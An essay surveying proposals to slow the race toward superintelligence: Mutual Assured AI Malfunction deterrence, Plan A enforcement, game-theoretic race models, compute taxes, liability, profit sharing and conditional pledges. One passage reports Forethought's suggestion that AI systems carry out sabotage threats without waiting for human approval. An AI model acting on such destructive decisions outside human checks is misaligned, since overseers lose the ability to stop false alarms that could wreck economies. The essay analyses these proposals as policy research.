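A government that can't persuade a rival to sign an agreement could threaten to disable the rival's most dangerous AI projects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for doing this, set out in a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected states to start making such threats with or without a plan, and wanted governments to prepare so that the threats would be less likely to start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a standoff based on threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome.

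### Why a state would threaten a rival

A state might fear that a rival will succeed in building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that nobody else could match, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Promises of peaceful use wouldn't help much, because Russia, for example, would not believe them from the United States. A state might also fear that the rival will lose control of its AI, which would endanger the rival's neighbors and allies as well. Together, these fears give a state reason to interfere whether or not it thinks superintelligence is controllable, so MAIM avoids the inconsistency that Bauschard found in Amodei's warnings about China.

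The first fear depends on a lead being decisive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) doubt that a lead would be. They argue that the United States and China are only months apart, that the trailing state could steal the leader's model, and that it could probably protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one before anyone caught up. They call this an intelligence recursion, which is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

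Governments must also believe in the danger before they act on it. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* puts the chance that China will come to expect such a loss of power at about 70%, and notes that the Chinese establishment may find the idea too futuristic. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. If China doesn't see the danger, that is a problem for MAIM, because the country that is behind has the most reason to make the threat.

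If both governments took the danger seriously, each would watch the other's projects. A government that saw its rival making a bid for dominance would first object, then interfere covertly, and attack the project openly only as a last resort. If both states expected this response, they would have less to gain from racing and would avoid the most alarming work, even without a formal agreement. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. Ordinary AI development could continue, because neither side would have a reason to risk a conflict over it.

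### Why data centers are the target

A large data center is much harder to hide or replace than an algorithm or a model's weights, which companies can copy almost instantly, or researchers, who can move. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. The chips come from a fragile supply chain, so replacing them could take a long time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centers large enough for governments to declare.

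MAIM's proponents suggest several ways to make the standoff more stable:

- Governments would tell each other which activities would provoke which responses. The clearest red line would be an intelligence recursion.
- They would keep talking, so that they could adjust those lines as the technology changed.
- They would build data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill civilians.
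- They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They would use inspections and other forms of transparency to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers.

Leaving AI projects open to a rival's interference conflicts with the pacing plans. Anthropic delayed a training run partly to improve the security of its models' weights, and some measures that keep out thieves would also keep out a rival government. Hendrycks and Khoja object only to protection that looks like a drastic escalation, but a suspicious rival might see other security measures that way too.

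### A worked example

Suppose a government values undisturbed success in building superintelligence at 10 and holding back at 0. If its rival disables the project, the government loses 5. Let *p* be the chance that the rival detects the project and stops it. The expected value of racing is

10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*.

This is positive as long as *p* is below two thirds. If success is worth *B* and a disabled project costs *C*, racing pays when

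*p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) derives the same condition for a state deciding whether to attack a coalition. Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, not their units.

| Value of success (*B*) | Cost of a disabled project (*C*) | Racing pays unless *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
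| 100 | 1 | 99% |

A high *p* is hard to reach, because the rival must notice the project, have the means to stop it in time, and be willing to use them. If the chance of each is 90%, given the ones before it, *p* is only 73%. That is enough to deter a state that values success at 10 and loses 5 if it fails, but not if it values success at 100. For *p* to reach 95%, each chance would have to be about 98%.

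*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The calculation assumes that some of them hold: nobody can do what is forbidden without crossing the red line, both sides know where the line is, and leaders act on what they stand to gain or lose.

### The difficulty of observing progress

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks *p* would be low. Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on new algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. When China's DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Governments would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough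 might come too fast for them to respond. More intensive spying could make matters worse, since a state that steals secrets to monitor a rival can also use them to catch up.

Arnold is just as worried about false alarms. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. A mistaken attack could start a war. Frequent mistakes would also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects an attack anyway gains less by holding back. If *f* is the chance that the rival disables the project of a state that is holding back, racing pays when

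*p* < (*B* + *fC*)/(*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 10, *C* at 5 and a 20% chance of a false alarm, the rival must stop a racing project 73% of the time instead of 67%. The change is modest, so the main harm from false alarms is the attacks they cause.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous. A frightened government might attack early with or without MAIM, and the talks and inspections they propose would give it better information. They also deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Critics object that a recursion might be over within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years.

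The point about the race is fair, but a doctrine that calls early attacks justified could also make them more likely. The comparison with critical infrastructure is weaker because a power grid failure is obvious, while no comparable event marks when AI research becomes fully autonomous. A foreign intelligence agency would have to work out from outside when a company's staff had stopped making the decisions. A limit on the size of a training run would be easier to observe, but it wouldn't catch recursive self-improvement that relied on many small experiments.

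### The size of the prize

Some critics think no threat could outweigh the benefits a state expects from superintelligence. If a government believes that superintelligence would bring it limitless wealth and power, *B* is enormous and the required *p* approaches 100%. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organization, reached a similar conclusion by considering the cost. They argued that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. In the example, *C* would then be close to zero, and a state would race if it saw any chance of success.

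Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND argument by imagining a rival that pursues superintelligence at all costs. Other states could still slow it down, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that money would not go to research. If protection costs *h* whether or not the project succeeds, racing pays only when

*p* < (*B* − *h*)/(*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 100, *C* at 5 and *h* at 20, the required chance falls from 95% to 76%. But effective protection also lowers *p*, so the rival might still gain overall. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats aimed only at the riskiest methods could steer the rival toward safer ones, which would be useful even if the rival kept going.

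The RAND argument also overlooks a point in MAIM's favor. A state that gives up only its most dangerous research can keep earning money from its data centers, while a state that is attacked loses them. *C* is therefore well above zero, but it would have to be very large to deter a government that believed superintelligence had unlimited value.

Fear of losing control reduces the expected gain from successfully building superintelligence. If a government sees a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 100 in a catastrophe, that expected gain is only 20. With *C* at 5, an 80% chance of being stopped is then enough to deter it.

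Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that this fear would hold anyone back. In his mathematical model of two competitors, a state that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's AI gets out of control. The danger is the same whichever state goes first, so it doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. Each state then prefers a small chance of controlling the technology to none, and small disasters along the way don't change that preference. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before a race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

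Tan's result assumes that a state can't stop its rival by holding back. If the state could disable the rival's project, holding back would no longer mean accepting a catastrophe caused by the rival, and the danger would again be a reason not to race. So fear of losing control would strengthen deterrence, but only between states that were already confident they could stop each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan, arguing that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

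### Differences from nuclear deterrence

MAIM works quite differently from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | Progress on a threatening AI project |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
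| What each side needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | The means to disable the rival's project in time |
| How long it must work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify each other's restraint |

Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on a readiness to strike first. The Cold War peace held because neither side could gain from doing so. He and his RAND colleagues also doubt that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. In the meantime, each government would study the other's research "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misunderstanding could start a war.

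Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that the prospect of losing its project is enough to deter a state, even if it wouldn't know who disabled the project. Because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, it doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though reality never fully matched the theory, and that MAIM would have to work for a much shorter time.

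This answers the objection that MAIM lacks a second strike, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would be peaceful. The Iranian example is also weak evidence, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data center would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a government might well hesitate to order it. The RAND team may have overstated the number of targets, since a state would need to disable only the project that alarmed it. But the fewer facilities it hit, the more chips the rival would have left to start again. Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger argument when they say that a race without deterrence would be dangerous too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

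Several researchers have proposed making AI projects harder to disable instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also spread out and protect its own data centers and prepare society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Neither approach is meant to slow AI development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could make a preventive attack less likely by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries.

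Whether states should leave data centers open to attack or protect them depends mostly on whether superintelligence would arrive gradually or suddenly. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, coming sooner in some fields than others, which would give rivals time to adapt. If he is right, threats to attack data centers would create a danger of war for little benefit. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a sudden leap, well-protected data centers would help whichever state made it first.

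### If progress comes from algorithms or dispersed compute

MAIM can still work as algorithms improve. Researchers still need many chips to test new ideas, as Kaplan has said, so a rival could slow their work by disabling a large data center. Better algorithms weaken the threat when they let a small or scattered group of chips do what once required a large one. The rival is then less likely to notice the project, and an attack on any one building does less damage. In the example, both *p* and *C* fall, and the lower *C* raises the value of *p* that the rival needs. If *B* is 10 and *C* drops from 5 to 1, the required chance rises from 67% to 91%.

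An attack also can't destroy what researchers have learned. A state that kept copies of its algorithms and weights could resume work on other chips, perhaps ahead of the state that attacked it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a state would have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. They consider a standoff that relied only on missiles dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that AI tools will help governments verify restraint if development becomes less centralized, but Arnold objects that such tools might arrive too late. Most of the relevant chips are still in large data centers, so MAIM is more workable now than it is likely to be later.

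### An alternative to an agreement, or a way to enforce one

In its simplest form, MAIM is an alternative to a treaty, with each state relying on its own spies and means of disruption. But nearly everything that would make the standoff safer, including agreed red lines, inspections and limits on protecting data centers, requires the two sides to cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and call MAIM's tools "scaffolding" for agreements. They argue that wary states wouldn't accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

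Plan A, the proposal for a ten-year delay, uses threats in this second way, to enforce a deal. Mowshowitz calls its mechanism "a version of MAIM" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and the AI Futures Project calls it mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could expect to lose its new data centers if the deal broke down, because the other could easily reach them. The chips might also need regular permission from the rival to keep running.

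If the deal broke down, both countries would fall back on reserves of chips that they had agreed to keep in "cold storage", where neither side would threaten them. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, the reserves would be smaller than the active stock and would reflect the balance of power before the deal. A country that cheated could therefore expect to return to roughly its old position, with far fewer chips. The author thinks the owner would probably destroy its own data centers before the rival could seize them, so no bombing would be needed. Another member of the team puts the chance that a slowdown deal collapses or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%, which is why the provision matters.

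Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether a state would carry out the threat. The plan lets the world's stock of chips grow about 10,000-fold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2040 with the chips intact, progress that would once have taken a year might take less than a day. The other side would have to detect the violation and respond within hours.

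China might also not want to respond if the United States cheated. By carrying out the threat, China would lose its own new data centers. Under Forethought's reading of the plan, it would also lose the factories and robots that could quickly replace them, which by then would be most of the physical economy. The reserves would also leave China relatively weaker. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's active compute and China 20%, but the reserves would preserve the old shares of 80% and 8%. China would therefore go from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. This is the most serious problem with the scheme, because the weaker party would lose more by enforcing the deal.

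Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. This would remove doubts about a government's willingness to act, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it. Limiting the number of chips from the start seems safer, and Forethought leans toward it, although progress would then come from algorithms, which cheaters could steal more easily.

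A milder version would let countries switch off each other's chips without destroying them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an operating license that each group of states could withhold from the others. States would rarely use this veto, but those that were behind could threaten to use it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. The veto might no longer be enough if the leaders pulled very far ahead, and it wouldn't stop algorithms from improving.

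Deterrence can also rest on the threat to start racing again. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which each country watches the other and resumes development if it discovers cheating. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the time needed to catch up falls to less than six months once two years have passed, and the leader has less time to discover cheating and respond. Deterring a cheater therefore requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one party.

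Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. Doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. These figures depend on assumed values for each country's gains and losses, so they aren't forecasts. But the deadline in Gan's model comes from the growth of computing power, so a cap on chips would postpone it.

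## The case for changing developers' incentives

A threat of sabotage makes racing less attractive to a rival state, but companies respond to more ordinary pressures, such as taxes, lawsuits, contracts and competitors' actions. People who want to use these pressures think developers race because racing is profitable. A ban leaves the rewards of racing in place, so every company still gains by evading the ban or lobbying to weaken it. If slowing down were more profitable, companies would have much less reason to do either.

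### The race as a game

Axios described the labs' position in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies face the same choice between racing and slowing down. The table shows one company's profit in arbitrary units.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
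| Company races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows, the company earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, it earns 2 by racing and nothing by slowing. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed.

Now suppose a company that races faces a penalty *t*. Racing earns 4 − *t* against a rival that slows, so slowing is better once *t* exceeds 1. Racing earns 2 − *t* against a rival that races, so slowing is better once *t* exceeds 2. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each company wants to do whatever the other does. Both could settle on slowing, but both could also keep racing, because neither gains by changing course alone.

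In that range, a company's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from slowing and 2 + 2*q* − *t* from racing. Slowing is better when

*q* > 2 − *t*.

With a penalty of 1.2, a company must be more than 80% sure that its rival will slow before slowing down itself, but only 20% sure if the penalty is 1.8. Penalties and verification can therefore partly replace each other.

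A reward for slowing has the same effect as an equal penalty on racing, but a payment a company receives whether or not it races has no effect.

Fear of a disaster affects incentives differently from a penalty, because one company's racing endangers both. Suppose that if either company races, each suffers an expected loss of *L*. Against a rival that slows, racing earns 4 − *L* and slowing earns 3, so slowing is better if *L* exceeds 1. Against a rival that races, the company bears the loss whatever it does, so racing is still better by 2, however large *L* is. Tan's argument about rival states rests on the same point. The argument weakens if a second racer adds to the danger, and if it adds more than 2 to each company's expected loss, slowing is better even against a rival that races.

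Some company leaders talk as if the danger already outweighs the temptation to race while others pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that when Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, their companies need a penalty for racing less than they need assurance that the others will pause. But such remarks aren't binding, and a company that planned to race could make them too.

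### What the formal models depend on

The formal literature on AI races starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

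Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, the risk falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five. It also falls as *μ* rises, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

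In this model, the race is more dangerous when each team knows its own capability. With two teams and the same parameter values, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. These results depend on strong assumptions: the winner takes everything, only the winner's level of safety affects the chance of disaster, and each team chooses once and can't react to the others.

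When companies can react to each other, openness about their progress usually makes slowing down easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, only keeping pace is stable. These ranges match the ones in the simple game, but here danger alone can end the race, partly because a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival doesn't. Slowing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

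In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is permanent and find that better monitoring can also backfire. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for confirmation, so each may prefer to stop second. If trust is moderate, improving monitoring can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it.

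Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs to estimate how much competition might matter. In the model, the labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximize the labs' joint value, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopted the limit, its rivals would reduce the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. This would achieve only 27% of the improvement from a common limit, leaving the risk at 57%.

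Gan took the 75% risk from racing from the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition to make racing labs spend half their compute on research, so these figures aren't forecasts. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, a common limit lowers it by 21 percentage points, not 69. The model can still help identify where to intervene. In the 75% case, if arriving early no longer improved a lab's chance of winning the main commercial prize, the risk would fall to 12%, even though each lab would still ignore most of the danger it created for the others.

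### A tax on training compute

Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms people who don't profit from it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count the risk of catastrophe among the harms that AI companies impose on others without paying for them. Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, proposed a tax on training runs that would rise faster than their size. If it rose with the square of the compute, for example, a developer would pay a hundred times as much for a run ten times as large, and frontier developers would pay most of the tax.

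Former presidential candidate Andrew Yang also supports a compute tax, according to Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), which quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying in mid-2026 that the idea had become "much more mainstream" within three months. But many related proposals have other aims. Senator Sanders wants a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxing each company's FLOP to discourage waste.

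The tax would slow a race only if it cost a company more than the company gained by racing, and outsiders can only guess at that gain. Faivre and Cen warn that if the rate is too low, companies may treat the tax as a fee and keep racing. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of revenue probably does little to slow AI down. A government that came to depend on the revenue would have a reason to keep the rate too low.

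Better algorithms would also reduce the tax. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a tax of 1.5 on reaching that capability shrinks to 0.5 a year later, too little to change anyone's choice in the game. A reader of *Data Taxation*, a proposal to tax the data used in training, suggested a levy on any model with at least 30% as many parameters as the current leader. That threshold would move with the frontier, though parameters are a poor measure of capability. The same reader doubted that a tax was the right tool, since corrective taxes work best with many actors and perhaps fewer than five companies could win the race. With so few, a regulator could give each one a limit.

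If only one country imposes the tax, its companies pay it and their foreign rivals don't. A tax above 2 would make the taxed companies slow down even if a foreign company kept racing, and they would earn nothing. They might also move their training abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects to slowing AI this way at all, arguing that higher productivity would lower prices and eventually create jobs.

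A tax has a political advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under liability law, a company's expected penalty for racing is the chance that racing causes harm multiplied by what the company would have to pay. Suppose racing adds a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But if the company can pay only $1 trillion, its expected payment is $10 billion, so liability gives it only a tenth of the incentive to avoid the risk that it would have if it could pay in full.

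The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring AI developers to carry insurance, which would make them pay before anything went wrong. Insurers would charge more for riskier work and would want to inspect it. Weil also wants courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents, to reflect the larger disasters that the same conduct could have caused. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and would probably limit what they covered. If a law required unlimited cover, insurers might refuse to sell it, and the requirement would amount to a ban.

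In Tan's model of two competitors, a catastrophe does harm *D* to each, and liability is high enough only if a company that causes one expects to owe 2*D*, the full harm to both. With less liability, the competitors will under some conditions deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. Tan accepts that no court could collect 2*D* after human extinction, but replies that the same alignment failure could also cause a smaller disaster. Because a company can't tell in advance which it will be, the threat of liability still deters it. He is right that some deterrent remains, but the company will count only the disasters after which someone could make it pay. The deterrent is therefore weakest when the worst outcomes make up most of the risk.

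### Sharing profits or access

Companies could also agree that whoever wins must share the gains with those that held back. If a company that races alone must give *x* to the one that slowed, it keeps 4 − *x* and the slower company gets *x* instead of nothing. When *x* is above 1, a company earns more by slowing if its rival also slows, and when *x* is above 2, which is half of the winner's profit, it earns more by slowing whatever its rival does. Unlike a tax, these payments take no money out of the industry.

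Tan recommends such sharing through windfall clauses, which are promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits. He thinks it would complement verification, which can slow a race during development but leaves it unstable near the end, when one side might rush to win. Gan's model supports the general idea. In it, if the main prize makes up a quarter of the labs' total value instead of half, the labs cut research from 50% to about 8% of their compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%.

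Most current plans would share profits with the public instead of with rivals. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* is one example, and Altman has proposed an American Equity Fund. If companies care only about profit and keep part of every extra dollar, a profit tax doesn't change their choice, because a pre-tax payoff of 4 is still worth more after tax than a payoff of 3. The tax can change their choice only if they also weigh the danger, which it doesn't reduce. Suppose each company expects a loss of 0.5 if either company races. With a 60% profit tax, a company whose rival slows gets 1.1 from racing and 1.2 from slowing. Against a rival that races, racing is still better. Cheap open-weight models might also make winning less profitable, without any tax or agreement.

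A promise to share is hard to enforce when it matters most, because a company with overwhelming power could refuse to pay. Companies that were simply behind could claim they had held back. Sharing access to the winning model, not just money, would benefit other companies sooner but could spread dangerous capabilities and help the recipients catch up. An agreement among competitors to share their winnings would also raise antitrust questions.

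### Public purchases and credits for safety

A government could promise in advance to buy AI services only from developers whose systems met a safety standard. In 2009, donors launched a similar commitment, worth $1.5 billion, to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a similar approach for AI that would give developers a tax credit for safety research, offer incentives to buyers of secure products, and recover tax benefits from unsafe developers.

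Sharing a fixed budget among the companies that slow down can take less money than offering each company a separate reward. Suppose the government offers contracts worth 2.2 in total, split equally among the companies that slow. If both slow, each earns 3 + 1.1 = 4.1, more than the 4 it could earn by racing. If only one slows, it gets the full 2.2, more than the 2 it could earn by racing as well. Each company therefore does better by slowing, whatever the other does. To achieve this with separate rewards, the government would have to offer each company more than 2, or more than 4 in total.

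A credit for safety research would slow development only if companies had to slow down to qualify. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want to make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable", so a company could collect their credit without slowing down. Gan's model suggests that if every lab used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, the risk would fall to 4%. The model probably exaggerates the labs' response, because it assumes they lose no income when they move compute away from customers.

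Private customers may also be worth much more to a company than government contracts, which would limit what purchases could achieve.

### Commitments that depend on others

A company that slows down alone risks getting 0 while its rival gets 4. It can avoid this risk by signing a pledge that takes effect only if the rival signs too. If the rival refuses, both keep racing and get 2 each, as they would have done anyway. If both sign, they get 3 each. Neither loses anything by signing, even without a penalty.

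But once the pledge takes effect, a company can still get a payoff of 4 by secretly breaking it. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and both companies go back to racing once one discovers the other cheating. The cheater gains 1 a month until it is discovered and loses 1 a month afterwards. In a 12-month slowdown, it comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than six months. Cheating would be more tempting if it gave the company a lasting lead.

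Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This depended on verification systems that didn't yet exist, which would also have to prevent anyone from using the slowdown to secretly get ahead. Favaro and Clark thought this would be hard, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and the equipment has many ordinary uses. They cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a sign that verification is possible, but added that such systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

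The statement is a prediction about Anthropic's behavior, not a binding promise. Anthropic doesn't specify how many developers must join, how much they must slow, or for how long, so any frontier developer that refused could give it a reason to continue. The statement is still useful if rivals believe it, because it raises the probability *q* they assign to Anthropic slowing. But no company will slow if each waits for the others to do so first.

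**The researchers' pledge.** In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge by individual researchers rather than companies. Each researcher would promise to stop capabilities work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposed labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The idea drew partly on the example of synthetic biologists who had agreed to halt their work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

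A survey would first identify which terms researchers might accept. A secure website would then verify signers' employment and keep their names secret unless the pledge took effect. It would publish the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs, to show how close the pledge was to taking effect. The proposer expected even a failed attempt to be informative, since researchers' reluctance to act would weaken the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

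The proposal left *N* and *K* open, and its author wasn't in a position to organize it. Signers could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences. The author knew of no completely safe way to verify a work email address without the employer finding out.

The rule that every lab must reach *N* protects signers from stopping while a rival continues, but it gives the most reluctant lab a veto. If six labs had hundreds of signers each and the seventh fell one short, nobody would stop. Dropping the weaker labs from the list might not help. One reader estimated that some of them were only two to five months behind, so a year-long stoppage would need their researchers too. As AI systems do more of the research, a walkout would slow a company down less, and the author agreed that researchers may be losing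 their chance to have a major impact.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a different trigger. Developers would pause certain work when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume once it met safety thresholds. In the mildest version, only public pressure would hold them to this. In other versions, developers would agree with each other to pause, or a single auditor would test several companies' models and all the companies would pause if any model failed. In the strictest version, the law would require the tests and the pause, so a company would not have to rely on its rivals' promises.

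## The case that open-weight models discourage frontier spending

Open-weight models might make racing less profitable. If customers have a good free alternative, a company earns less from a frontier model, and investors may put less money into the next one. Unlike a tax on racing or an agreement to share profits, this doesn't require a legislature or a group of rivals to act.

### Ball's claim

Dean Ball argued that open-weight models discourage spending on frontier AI on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, he called the models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex". Ball had advised the White House on AI policy before he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He meant the remark as a criticism, and was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who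 want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so excited about open models.

Ball narrowed the claim when people challenged it, according to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026). He said that open models spread AI to users about as fast as closed ones do, but slow improvement in the best models. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, replied that putting AI to use is also a form of acceleration. Both can be right, since Chilson was talking about adoption rather than the frontier.

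Ball also predicted that if private companies could no longer make money from frontier models, the state might end up providing AI as a "digital public infrastructure", an outcome he called "full AI communism". He recalled that some accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data center, costing at least $10 billion, where startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away. If governments paid for frontier models, the slowdown he describes would probably end, because public funding doesn't depend on what a model earns.

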